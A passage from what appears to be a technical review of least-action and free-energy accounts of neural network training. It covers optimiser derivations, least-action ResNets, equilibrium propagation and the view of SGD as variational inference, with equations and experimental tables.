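$$m\ddot{\hat w}+\mu\dot{\hat w} = -\frac{1}{r^2}\nabla L(\hat w),$$

where the gradient on the right is the part that changes direction. A longer weight vector turns more slowly, as if its learning rate were $\eta/r^2$. To lowest order $|\dot w|^2=|\nabla L(\hat w)|^2/(\mu^2r^2)$. Inserting this and dropping the small second derivative leaves a linear equation for $r^4$, with the solution

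$$r^2(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2\eta(1+\rho)}{(1-\rho)^3}\int_0^t e^{-\frac{4\lambda}{1-\rho}(t-\tau)}\,|\nabla L(\hat w(\tau))|^2\,d\tau+e^{-\frac{4\lambda}{1-\rho}t}\,r^4(0)}$$

So the network divides its learning rate by the square root of a decaying sum of its past squared gradients. RMSProp, an existing optimiser, was designed to do this. It keeps a running average $G$ of squared gradients and divides each step by $\sqrt G$, which in continuous time has the same form as $r^2$. Weight decay sets how quickly past gradients lose their influence. Without it, they accumulate indefinitely, as in the older optimiser AdaGrad. The likeness is in functional form only, because RMSProp in practice tracks each weight separately, whereas a normalised filter, a small group of weights that scans an image, has a single length.

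According to the formula, the effect should vanish at small learning rates, because the integral carries a factor of $\eta$. Momentum should amplify it, because the factor $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)^3$ rises from 1 at $\rho=0$ to 1,900 at $\rho=0.9$. Tanaka and Kunin tested both predictions on VGG-11 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. In one group they let the filter lengths evolve, and in the other they reset each filter to its original length after every step. At a learning rate of about 0.001, the two groups trained almost identically. At about 0.03, the networks whose filter lengths could change reached higher test accuracy. This advantage also depended on high momentum, and weight decay improved the results further.

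These experiments do test the theory, and every effect goes in the predicted direction, but they are weaker tests of the exact formula. Freezing the length also freezes the effective learning rate at its initial value, so any mechanism that lowers the rate at the right time might produce a similar gap. Arora, Li and Lyu had earlier shown that normalisation tunes the learning rate automatically in a simpler setting, without momentum or weight decay. The Lagrangian account adds momentum and weight decay, and gives a closed formula for their combined effect.

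### Deriving optimisers from a chosen action

Since 2025 several groups have proposed other actions for training, with different assumptions and different products.

Holanda and Cunha (2026), in *Backpropagation as Dirac-bracket dynamics of dissipative training*, use a construction that Harry Bateman devised and Chad Galley later generalised. They assume that training is the motion of a damped particle, and they give the particle a fictitious twin. For gradient flow with constant friction $\mu$, the Lagrangian reduces to

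$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\dot w_1\cdot w_2-\dot w_2\cdot w_1\right)-L(w_1)+L(w_2)$$

Varying $w_1$ gives $\mu\dot w_2=-\nabla L(w_1)$, and varying $w_2$ gives $\mu\dot w_1=-\nabla L(w_2)$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ start equal, they stay equal, and each follows gradient flow. This removes the first-order obstacle without requiring any mass to go to zero. However, the twin absorbs the energy the particle loses, and any small difference between them grows. The same construction also gives momentum and Nesterov's method.

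Holanda and Cunha also derive backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient layer by layer from the output backwards. They treat the outputs of the layers as extra coordinates and the network's equations as rigid constraints on them, like the links of a robot arm. The loss acts only on the last link, and the error signals of backpropagation are the forces in the joints. They confirmed the equations numerically to machine precision and trained a network by integrating the constrained motion, without a backward pass. These results verify the mathematics but do not provide a new prediction about where training goes.

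Pehle and Slotine (2026), in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, keep a single copy of the weights and change the potential. In ordinary Euclidean space their action is

$$A=\frac12\int\left(|\dot w|^2+\eta^2|\nabla L|^2\right)ds=\frac12\int|\dot w+\eta\nabla L|^2\,ds+\eta\left(L_{\text{start}}-L_{\text{end}}\right)$$

Completing the square gives the second form, whose last term is constant once the endpoints are fixed. The integral is never negative, and it is zero only if $\dot w=-\eta\nabla L$. Gradient flow therefore minimises this action among all paths with the same endpoints, which is a stronger property than stationarity. But the Lagrangian contains the squared gradient instead of the loss, and completing the square works for other first-order flows too.

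In the full version, a metric sets how the action measures distance between weights. Pehle and Slotine choose one that combines the effect of each layer on the output with a simple term for each weight. This gives a new learning rule and a bound on how much the trained network's outputs can change if one training example changes. The metric is an assumption, since the action does not determine it. Pehle and Slotine list as a limitation that their experiments were narrow, using the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

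*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, which appeared in October 2026, argues for a particular metric. Its potential energy is the variational free energy, and its moving object is a probability distribution, or belief, with parameters $\lambda$ (no longer the weight-decay constant). The cost of changing a belief over a short time $\tau$ is the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one. Divided by $\tau^2$, this cost approaches

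$$\tfrac12\,\dot\lambda^{\mathsf T}F(\lambda)\,\dot\lambda,$$

which the paper calls the "kinetic energy of beliefs". $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the distribution. This energy does not depend on the choice of units. Under ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, replacing a parameter $u$ with $v=10u$ makes the resulting change in $u$ a hundred times smaller at the same learning rate.

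The derivation then adds friction as a separate force outside the Lagrangian and takes the massless limit. The result is natural gradient descent, $\dot\lambda\propto-F^{-1}\nabla F_{\mathrm{var}}$, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998. This result depends on the friction and the limit as much as on the action. The paper acknowledges that a simpler argument, limiting the KL divergence of each step, would justify the same update, and it treats the link to the brain's energy use as speculation.

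Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, start from planning instead of physics. Other researchers have put an action into a network's training objective as a penalty, whereas Vastola and colleagues use one to rank whole learning paths. They assume that a good learner keeps both its loss and its speed low, and cares less about the distant future:

$$J=\int_0^\infty\left(\frac{1}{2\eta}|\dot w|^2+c\,L(w)\right)e^{-\gamma t}\,dt$$

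The constant $c$ weights the loss, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which later times lose weight in $J$. The loss enters with a plus sign, unlike in mechanics, so the best path minimises $J$. The Euler–Lagrange equation is $\ddot w=\gamma\dot w+\eta c\nabla L$. In a valley of curvature $k$, the optimal path decays at the rate $\sqrt{\gamma^2/4+\eta ck}-\gamma/2$. When $\gamma$ is large, later times count for little, and this rate is about $\eta ck/\gamma$, the rate of gradient descent. When $\gamma=0$, all times count equally, and the rate is $\sqrt{\eta ck}$, so a direction with four times the curvature converges only twice as fast.

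Vastola and colleagues identify the long-horizon case with momentum, but the resemblance is partial. The optimal path in a quadratic valley never overshoots, because it is calculated using the valley's shape, while heavy momentum makes real optimisers oscillate. Changing the metric in $J$ produces natural gradient descent. Further assumptions about a learner that estimates the local slope and curvature from noisy gradients lead to an approximation of Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. In small tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, an Adam-like version of the long-horizon rule generally beat SGD and did about as well as Adam or worse.

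Guo and Schölkopf (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, reach Adam by another route and make the boldest claim of the group. They postulate that learning in general searches for stationary paths, and that for a model with $P$ parameters and log-likelihood $\ell$ the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2P}(\nabla\ell)^{\mathsf T}F^{-1}\nabla\ell-\ell$$

They treat $\ell$ as a field over the space of weights and show that the field equation holds at the maximum-likelihood solution. To obtain a learning rule, they equate the first term with the kinetic energy of a particle of mass $1/P$ and conclude that $\dot w=F^{-1/2}\nabla\ell$, which Adam and RMSProp approximate by keeping only the diagonal of $F$. They also derive Bellman's equation, the basis of much reinforcement learning, from a constrained optimisation they describe as textbook material.

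The argument is weakest in the step from the field to the particle. Equating two kinetic energies determines the speed of the weights but not their direction, because any rotation of $F^{-1/2}\nabla\ell$ has the same length and also satisfies the equation. The direction that gives Adam is therefore an additional assumption.

The two derivations of Adam also explain its square root differently. Guo and Schölkopf get it by splitting a quadratic form in two, while Vastola and colleagues attribute it to planning far ahead, in an objective where the loss has the opposite sign. Both derivations arrive at a rule that engineers already used, so recovering Adam is not evidence for one over the other. Guo and Schölkopf call for experiments as the next step. In *Physics of Learning*, an invited workshop talk in July, Guo (2026) presented the idea as "The Least Action Principle of Modern Machine Learning".

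## Least action as a rule for designing networks and learning rules

An engineer can also choose an action first and then build a network or learning rule that makes it small or stationary. When this works, it shows that the action is useful for design, but not that ordinary training obeys a least-action principle, because the designer chose the action. In most of this work, the moving object is a data point passing through the layers of a network, or the activity of neurons as they process an input, rather than the weight vector.

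### Moving the data as little as possible

A residual network, or ResNet, is a chain of blocks that each add a correction to their input. If $x_k$ represents an image after $k$ blocks, the next block outputs

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k(x_k)$$

Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, treat $x_k$ as the position of a particle, the block number as time and $v_k$ as a velocity. The network then carries every image along a path, until a final classifier can separate the classes. Many networks fit the same training data, and Karkar and colleagues look for the one that moves the data least:

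$$\min_w\; \mathcal{C}(w) = \sum_x \sum_k |v_k(x_k)|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(w) = 0$$

Up to a constant factor, $\mathcal{C}$ is kinetic energy. There is no potential energy, so $\mathcal{C}$ is the action of free particles, and the loss only restricts where they can end up. The path between two given points that minimizes $\mathcal{C}$ is a straight line covered in equal steps. For a single point moved a distance of 3 through nine blocks, $\mathcal{C}$ is $9\times(1/3)^2=1$ with equal steps and 9 with a single jump.

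The problem belongs to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. A known theorem shows that the least kinetic energy of a continuous flow equals the least total squared distance between starting and end points. Karkar and colleagues use it to prove, under assumptions about the loss and the classifier, that a minimiser exists and is an optimal transport map. Such maps are fairly smooth except on a small set, which is the theoretical reason to expect better generalisation.

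In practice, the algorithm alternates between running SGD for a few batches on $L(w)+\mathcal{C}(w)/\lambda$ and raising $\lambda$ by an amount proportional to the remaining loss. The penalty $\mathcal{C}(w)$ therefore counts for less and less as long as the network misfits its data.

Karkar and colleagues first trained ordinary nine-block ResNets from different random starting weights and found that networks with a lower transport cost scored higher on test images. The scale of the starting weights could have caused both the lower cost and the higher scores. They then tested the effect of transport cost more directly by adding the penalty, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over repeated runs. ResNeXt is a larger relative of ResNet, and the last column gives results with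 the weight of the penalty held constant.

| Task and network | Training images | No penalty | Adaptive penalty | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet | 100 | 56.4 | 70.0 | – |
| MNIST, ResNet | 500 | 90.8 | 90.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 100 | 27.0 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 4,000 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 50,000 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 5,000 | 34.7 | 38.0 | 38.4 |
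| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 50,000 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt | 50,000 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 76.0 |

The penalty helps mostly when data are scarce, with a large gain of nearly 14 points on 100 digits, but it isn't reliable. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, the adaptive version did worse than no penalty. On a toy problem of two concentric circles of points, with a 100-block network, it raised accuracy from 99.4% to 99.8% with batch normalisation but lowered it from 89.1% to 75.7% without. On CIFAR-100, the fixed penalty did about as well as the adaptive one, so the adaptive scheme derived from the constraint adds little there.

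These gains are evidence against the idea that ordinary training already minimises this action, since the penalty would then have changed nothing. Karkar and colleagues do find that ordinary ResNets tend towards low transport cost. They believe this comes partly from small starting weights, and that gradient descent does not change the size of the moves much.

### Gradients from a nudge

Backpropagation is awkward for a brain or an analogue circuit, because it needs a separate backward pass that reuses the forward weights. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, obtains the gradient by running the same system twice. It applies to networks whose activity $s$ settles, for a given input, at a minimum of an energy $E(s,w)$. Pourcel, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Equilibrium Propagation to Lagrangian systems with arbitrary boundary conditions*,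 describe the procedure:

1. Let the activity settle at the minimum of $E$. This free state $s^0$ is the network's answer.
2. Add a small multiple of the loss, so that the energy becomes $E(s,w)+\beta\,\ell(s)$, and let the activity settle again at a slightly better state $s^\beta$.
3. Compare how the energy depends on the weights in the two states:

$$\frac{d\,\ell(s^0)}{dw} = \lim_{\beta\to0}\frac1\beta\left[\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}(s^\beta,w)-\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}(s^0,w)\right]$$

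To derive the formula, let $G(w,\beta)$ be the minimum of the nudged energy over $s$. At a minimum, small changes in $s$ have no first-order effect on this energy, so $\partial G/\partial\beta=\ell(s^\beta)$ and $\partial G/\partial w=\partial E/\partial w$ at $s^\beta$. The mixed second derivative of $G$ does not depend on the order of differentiation, so equating its two forms at $\beta=0$ gives the formula.

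For example, suppose one neuron has energy $\tfrac12(s-wx)^2$ and loss $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, where $x=1$, $w=0.5$ and the target $y$ is 1. The free state is 0.5 and the true gradient is $-0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$ the neuron settles at 0.545, and the formula gives a gradient of $-0.455$. This 9% error approaches zero as $\beta$ does.

In a Hopfield network, where pairs of neurons interact through symmetric weights, each weight's update depends only on the activities of the two neurons it connects. Kendall (2021), in *A Gradient Estimator for Time-Varying Electrical Networks with Non-Linear Dissipation*, calls the nudged energy $E+\beta\ell$ a "free energy". This is different from the thermodynamic, variational and Bayesian free energies.

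### From a settled state to a whole trajectory

A network that has to settle into a steady state can only learn to map a fixed input to a fixed output. Kendall proposed removing this limit for electrical circuits by replacing the energy with an action. The whole trajectory of the activity, $s(t)$, then makes the action stationary while the input changes, and the nudge adds $\beta$ times the loss at each moment to the Lagrangian.

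The difficulty lies at the ends of the trajectory. The short argument above requires that small changes of $s$ leave the action unchanged. Unless those changes vanish at both ends, the boundary term that dropped out of the derivation of the Euler–Lagrange equation survives:

$$\delta A = \left[\delta s\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\dot s}\right]_0^T$$

According to Pourcel and colleagues, earlier proposals assumed fixed ends but gave no practical algorithm. Fixing the position at both ends removes the term, but the system can no longer just run forward from its starting state. Instead, a solver must repeatedly adjust the whole trajectory until it fits. Fixing the starting position and velocity allows a forward run, but the nudged and free trajectories then end in different places, so the term remains. It contains the derivative of the final state with respect to every weight, and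 computing that requires the kind of backward pass the method is meant to avoid.

Pourcel and colleagues instead make the two trajectories share their final position and velocity. This is easy if the Lagrangian is the same for $\dot s$ and $-\dot s$, because the reversed motion then also obeys the equations. The system first runs forward without the nudge. Then its velocity is reversed, and it runs again with the inputs and targets in reverse order and the nudge switched on. The nudge makes it stray slightly from the path it would otherwise retrace exactly, and the difference between the two runs, integrated over time, gives the gradient. The boundary term at the final time is zero because the nudge does not alter the state there. The term at the start is easy to compute, and it is zero if the starting position and momentum don't depend on the weights.

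This procedure already existed as Hamiltonian echo learning, which describes a system by its positions and momenta and derives the same forward run and echo without using an action. The Legendre transform, a standard change of variables in mechanics, replaces velocity with the momentum $p=\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\dot s$ and the Lagrangian with the Hamiltonian $H=p\cdot\dot s-\mathcal{L}$. Pourcel and colleagues prove that this transform maps the trajectories of one method onto those of the other, and that the two gradient estimates are identical. In a test with six neurons, the two estimates agreed almost perfectly with each other and with backpropagation through time, the standard method for sequences.

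The action view did lead to a new extension of the method to systems with friction. Multiplying the Lagrangian by $e^{\zeta t}$, as in the Lagrangians of optimisers, makes the system lose energy during the free run. During the echo, the friction must change sign and pump energy back in. On six coupled oscillators, the gradient estimates came within 10% of the correct values, but without the exponential weights, the errors for the masses and spring constants exceeded 100%. A physical device would need components with reversible friction, and Pourcel and colleagues have not yet tried their method on hardware. The echo also can't start until the free run ends, so the system can't learn while it is still responding.

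The action governs the network's activity during one input, not the path of the weights. The weights then follow the estimated gradient, and to the extent that the estimate is exact, they move as they would under backpropagation.

### Neurons that look ahead

*A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits* (Senn, Dold and colleagues, 2024) applies the least-action principle to the brain. Its Lagrangian is the sum of squared prediction errors inside neurons, plus $\beta$ times the error in the network's output. A neuron's prediction error is the difference between its voltage $u$ and the voltage $W\bar r$ predicted from its sensory inputs, where $\bar r$ is a smoothed version of the incoming firing rate $r$.

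This Lagrangian contains no velocity, so varying $u$ in the usual way would give only the condition $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial u=0$ and no equation of motion. Senn and colleagues vary a different quantity, the discounted average $\tilde u$ of the neuron's future voltage. The present voltage is then $u=\tilde u-\tau\,d\tilde u/dt$, where $\tau$ is the neuron's time constant, and the Euler–Lagrange equation becomes

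$$\left(1+\tau\frac{d}{dt}\right)\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u}=0$$

With $\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12(u-W\bar r)^2$ and $\bar r+\tau\,d\bar r/dt=r$, this becomes $\tau\dot u=-u+Wr$, the textbook equation for a leaky neuron. In the general equation, $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial u$ decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$, so after a brief transient the network stays at a stationary point of the momentary error energy. Senn and colleagues call this a moving equilibrium. Learning can therefore run continuously, without waiting for the network to settle. In simulations, their model learned to classify handwritten digits shown at ten per second.

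In the reviews and replies published by *eLife*, one reviewer asked why the ordinary variables $u$ and $\dot u$ would not do. The authors answered that they do not produce the first-order voltage dynamics that biophysics requires. The known dynamics thus guided the choice of variables, so although the principle organises those dynamics, recovering them does not confirm it.

The other reviewer noted that the main comparison was with a version of the model without look-ahead, and suspected that standard predictive coding with a well-chosen time constant might do as well. The authors replied with a formal argument that very short time constants make such networks unstable, but declined to add the simulations, so the look-ahead model remains untested against well-tuned predictive coding. They accepted the criticisms that nobody has observed the proposed learning rule in the brain and that a theorem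 about learning the error signals had left out some of its assumptions. The first reviewer's complaint about readability also had some force, since the reviewer, a computational neuroscientist, had needed to watch videos on the Euler–Lagrange equation to write the report.

### The least control

Equilibrium propagation uses a weak nudge, and noise can easily drown the small difference it produces. Meulemans, Zucchet and colleagues (2022), in *The least-control principle for local learning at equilibrium*, go to the opposite extreme. They consider a network whose activity follows $\dot s=f(s,w)$ until it settles. A controller adds a signal $\psi$ that pushes the network all the way to a state of minimal loss, using as little force as possible. Learning then reduces the force needed:

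$$\min_{w,s,\psi}\ \tfrac12|\psi|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(s,w)+\psi=0,\quad \nabla_s\ell(s)=0$$

The gradient with respect to the weights is $-(\partial f/\partial w)^{\mathsf T}\psi$. For an ordinary network, this makes the change in each weight proportional to the control signal at the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending one. In the one-neuron example, the controller needs a force of 0.5 to move the activity from 0.5 to 1. There $\tfrac12\psi^2$ equals the original loss, but in larger networks the two differ. If the loss is convex in the output and the required control falls to zero, the network reaches minimal loss without the controller.

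Meulemans and colleagues reached 98.1% accuracy on MNIST with a feedforward network, compared with 98.3% for backpropagation, and 77.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.6%. Their theory covers only systems that settle into a steady state, and finding the controlled state often takes more computation than both phases of the standard method for such networks.

The least-control principle resembles least action mainly in name. It minimises a squared force at one settled state rather than an integral over time. It is closer to predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by reducing prediction errors. For a feedforward network, the least-control objective is the limiting form of the variational free energy used in one predictive-coding model.

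### An action for the weights themselves

Betti and Gori (2019), in *Least Action Principles and Well-Posed Learning Problems*, return to the path of the weights. They have in mind a learner that watches a continuous stream such as video, so that $t$ is real time and not a count of training steps. Their "cognitive action" has several forms, one of which is

$$\Gamma[w]=\int_0^T e^{-t/\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2m}{2}|\ddot w|^2+\frac{\varepsilon\mu}{2}|\dot w|^2+V(w)\right)dt$$

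where the potential $V$ plays the role of the loss. All the terms enter with a plus sign. Betti and Gori prove that, for a given starting position and velocity, a path exists that truly minimises an action of this kind, whereas a mechanical path is often a saddle point. Without the acceleration term, the formula has the same structure as the objective that Vastola and colleagues later used to rank learning paths.

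The drawback of this guarantee is that the best weights at any moment depend on what happens later, which no learner can know. This is because the action contains $\ddot w$, so its Euler–Lagrange equation is of fourth order and comes with two extra conditions at the end time $T$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the exponential factor suppresses everything but the immediate future, the end conditions drop out, and the path obeys $m\ddot w+\mu\dot w=-\nabla V$. This is the equation for a particle with friction, which also describes gradient descent with momentum.

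That limit relies on an earlier theorem for a potential that does not change with time. For a learner watching a video, the potential changes with every frame. Betti and Gori prove that a minimum exists in this case too, but they don't prove that the dependence on the future disappears, and they report no experiments.

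## The view that stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference

An action describes a single path of the weights, but two SGD runs from the same starting point draw different batches and follow different paths. Researchers who study this noise therefore usually ask how the weights are distributed after a long time. Under certain conditions that distribution minimises a free energy, and some researchers conclude that SGD is a form of variational inference.

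### From random batches to a free energy

The random error in a gradient estimated from $b$ examples has covariance $C(w)/b$, where the matrix

$$C(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^{\mathsf T}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\mathsf T}$$

measures how much the gradients of individual examples disagree. If each step takes a time $\eta$, the error shifts the weights in one step by an amount with covariance $\eta^2C/b$. A continuous motion that picks up the same covariance in the same time is

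$$dw=-\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{b}}\;C(w)^{1/2}\,dW,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with very many tiny steps. This is a stochastic differential equation: gradient flow with random kicks. It assumes small steps and Gaussian errors. The second assumption is in dispute. According to Huang and Deng, some experiments found errors with much heavier tails, which would let the weights make occasional long jumps, and others have questioned that evidence.

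A single path of this equation is unpredictable, but the probability density $p(w,t)$ of the weights changes in a predictable way. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla L)+\frac{\eta}{2b}\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_j\big(C_{ij}\,p\big)$$

The first term carries probability downhill and the second spreads it out. Now suppose the noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same strength $\sigma^2$ in every direction and at every point. Then $C=\sigma^2I$, and with $T=\eta\sigma^2/(2b)$ the two terms combine into one:

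$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(p\,\nabla(L+T\log p)\big)$$

Up to a constant, $L+T\log p$ is the derivative of the thermodynamic free energy $F_{\mathrm{th}}=\mathbb{E}_p[L]-T\,S[p]$ with respect to $p$. Multiplying the equation by this derivative and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{dF_{\mathrm{th}}}{dt}=-\int p\,\big|\nabla(L+T\log p)\big|^2\,dw\;\le\;0$$

The free energy therefore falls at every moment until $L+T\log p$ has the same value everywhere, which makes $p$ the Gibbs distribution. In 1998 Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto proved the stronger result that this motion is steepest descent on the free energy when optimal transport supplies the distance between distributions. The distribution moves down $F_{\mathrm{th}}$ deterministically, even though each weight vector receives random kicks as it moves down the loss.

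The posterior under a flat prior has temperature $1/n$, so SGD samples from it if $\eta\sigma^2/(2b)=1/n$. Otherwise, SGD samples from a tempered version of the posterior.

Reaching the Gibbs distribution can take a very long time, because the weights must cross between valleys often enough to visit each in the right proportion. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) used this distribution in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* to compare the chances of ending in different minima. They had to let the process run for an exponentially long time, and they called their assumptions too restrictive for practical training.

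### Tuning SGD to match a posterior

A more modest version of the claim concerns the region around a single minimum of the loss. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, ask how to set the learning rate so that training produces a distribution as close as possible to the posterior. They do not argue that ordinary training does this.

They make four assumptions: the noise is Gaussian, its covariance $C$ is constant across the region the weights visit, the continuous equation is accurate, and the loss is a quadratic bowl $\tfrac12w^{\mathsf T}Aw$ that curves upward in every direction. The matrix $A$ holds the curvatures. The noise need not be isotropic. SGD then settles into a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance $\Sigma$ solves

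$$A\Sigma+\Sigma A=\frac{\eta}{b}\,C$$

The posterior is also a Gaussian centred there, with covariance $A^{-1}/n$, provided the loss includes the prior. For $d$ weights, the KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\big(n\,\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma)-\log\det\Sigma\big)+\text{const}$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Taking the trace of the equation for $\Sigma$ gives $\mathrm{Tr}(A\Sigma)=\frac{\eta}{2b}\mathrm{Tr}\,C$. Since $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\eta/b$, its log determinant is $d\log(\eta/b)$ plus a constant. Only the ratio $\eta/b$ is left to choose, and the divergence is smallest at

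$$\eta^*=\frac{2b}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}\,C}$$

The second factor is one over the average noise variance per weight. For isotropic noise, $\eta^*$ sets the temperature to $1/n$, and the match with the posterior is exact.

For other noise, SGD only partly matches the posterior. At $\eta^*$ the average loss above the minimum is $d/(2n)$, the same as under the posterior, but the distribution can have the wrong shape. Suppose a bowl has curvatures 2 and 8 and there are ten training examples, so that the posterior variances are 0.05 and 0.0125, as in the two valleys of the earlier example. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the best learning rate gives SGD a variance of 0.02 in both directions, which is 2.5 times too small along the gentle direction and 1.6 times too large along the steep one.

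A preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient in place of the learning rate, can correct the shape of the stationary distribution. Under the four assumptions, the choice $\frac{2b}{n}C^{-1}$ makes this distribution equal to the posterior. It takes smaller steps in directions with more noise. Storing and inverting such a matrix is impractical for large networks, so Mandt and colleagues also give a diagonal version with a separate rate for each weight. This version resembles AdaGrad and RMSProp, but it divides by the noise variance rather than its square root. In this analysis, momentum changes the size of the stationary distribution but not its shape.

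Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, measured the remaining KL divergence for linear and logistic regression on three datasets. For comparison, they ran black-box variational inference, a standard method that directly fits a simple distribution to the posterior.

| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
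| SGD, one rate per weight | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

Plain SGD with a well-chosen learning rate came closer to the posterior than the standard method on two of the three datasets, and the full preconditioner nearly removed the error. The diagonal preconditioner did worse than a single learning rate on the Skin dataset. An optimal diagonal rule could not do worse, because it could give every weight the same rate. The derivation of the diagonal rule treats a determinant as independent of the preconditioner, which holds when the noise, curvature and preconditioner share the same axes, but not in general.

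These results support SGD as a tool for Bayesian inference in regression models that takes little compute. Deep networks fit the assumptions less well. Their loss is highly degenerate, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes, so it does not curve upward in every direction. There are also proofs that SGD departs from the posterior. The noise must also act in every direction. Otherwise $C^{-1}$ does not exist, and the distribution can collapse onto fewer dimensions, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Mandt and colleagues assume that $C$ has full rank and suggest adding a little artificial noise if it does not.

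### Noise with a preferred direction

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, measured the rank of $C$ in neural networks. They used small networks so that they could compute all the eigenvalues of $C$. One had 13,338 weights and read handwritten digits, and another had 26,982 and classified CIFAR images. The rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. The noise was therefore far from isotropic, pushing the weights along a few hundred directions at most and barely moving them along the rest. The eigenvalues looked nearly the same after 20%, 40% and 100% of training, so the noise was roughly constant over time.

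Chaudhari and Soatto have a theorem that allows for such noise. They define the temperature as $T_0=\eta/(2b)$, leaving the strength of the noise inside $C$. They assume that the Fokker–Planck equation has a unique stationary distribution $p_{\mathrm{ss}}$, and use it to define a potential:

$$\Phi(w)=-T_0\log p_{\mathrm{ss}}(w)$$

The theorem is that the quantity

$$T_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ss}})=\mathbb{E}_p[\Phi]-T_0\,S[p]+\text{const}$$

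falls throughout training and reaches its minimum at $p_{\mathrm{ss}}$. The right side is a free energy with $\Phi$ in place of the loss. It is also a variational bound with a uniform prior, because it contains no term that favours some weights in advance. This is the sense in which SGD "performs variational inference", though for $\Phi$ and not for the loss that the engineer chose. The two coincide only if the noise is isotropic. Defining $\Phi$ through the answer invites the charge that the theorem is true by definition, but Chaudhari and Soatto also show that the gradient and the noise covariance determine $\Phi$, and that it does not depend on the learning rate or batch size.

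The bowl with curvatures 2 and 8 shows how much the potential $\Phi$ can differ from the loss. When the noise is proportional to the curvature, SGD spreads equally in both directions, so $\Phi$ is a round bowl. Anyone who inferred the loss from the stationary distribution would wrongly conclude that the two directions were equally steep.

The theorem splits the gradient into two parts. One part comes from $\Phi$ and the noise and, together with the random fluctuations, keeps the distribution stationary. The other is a force $j$ that moves the weights without changing their distribution. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that $j$ has zero divergence, so that it doesn't increase or decrease probability anywhere, and conclude that the most likely trajectories are closed loops. In physics, a stationary state with such currents is out of equilibrium, because at equilibrium every transition is as frequent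 as its reverse.

They looked for loops in a very small network, trained for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) on digits shrunk to seven by seven pixels. After discarding the first 1,000 epochs, they analysed the frequencies in the weight changes. Purely random changes would give a flat spectrum, but they found extra strength at low frequencies, and each weight stayed correlated with its past values over very long lags. The full gradient also remained large, shrinking only about threefold over the run.

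The long correlations are weak evidence, because a weight's position in a nearly flat direction changes slowly even at equilibrium. The low-frequency movements are stronger evidence, though any remaining slow drift downhill would add to them. Practical training also stops after far fewer epochs, a gap that Chaudhari and Soatto identify as a problem for future work.

Uneven noise does not always produce a current. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves for a quadratic model that the stationary state is reversible, with no current, exactly when the noise and curvature matrices commute, meaning they share the same axes. Noise proportional to the curvature commutes with it, so in the bowl above there is no current even though the potential differs from the loss. Itin's condition for a current is narrower than that of Chaudhari and Soatto, who state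 that the force $j$ appears whenever the noise is not isotropic.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, tested the idea of a modified loss on a larger network. They continued training an already trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet and tracked its weights along two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. The weights spread about equally along both, as expected if the noise is proportional to the curvature. A Gibbs distribution on the training loss would have had about six times the variance along the flatter direction. At least in these directions, the ordinary free energy gives the wrong shape for the distribution of the weights.

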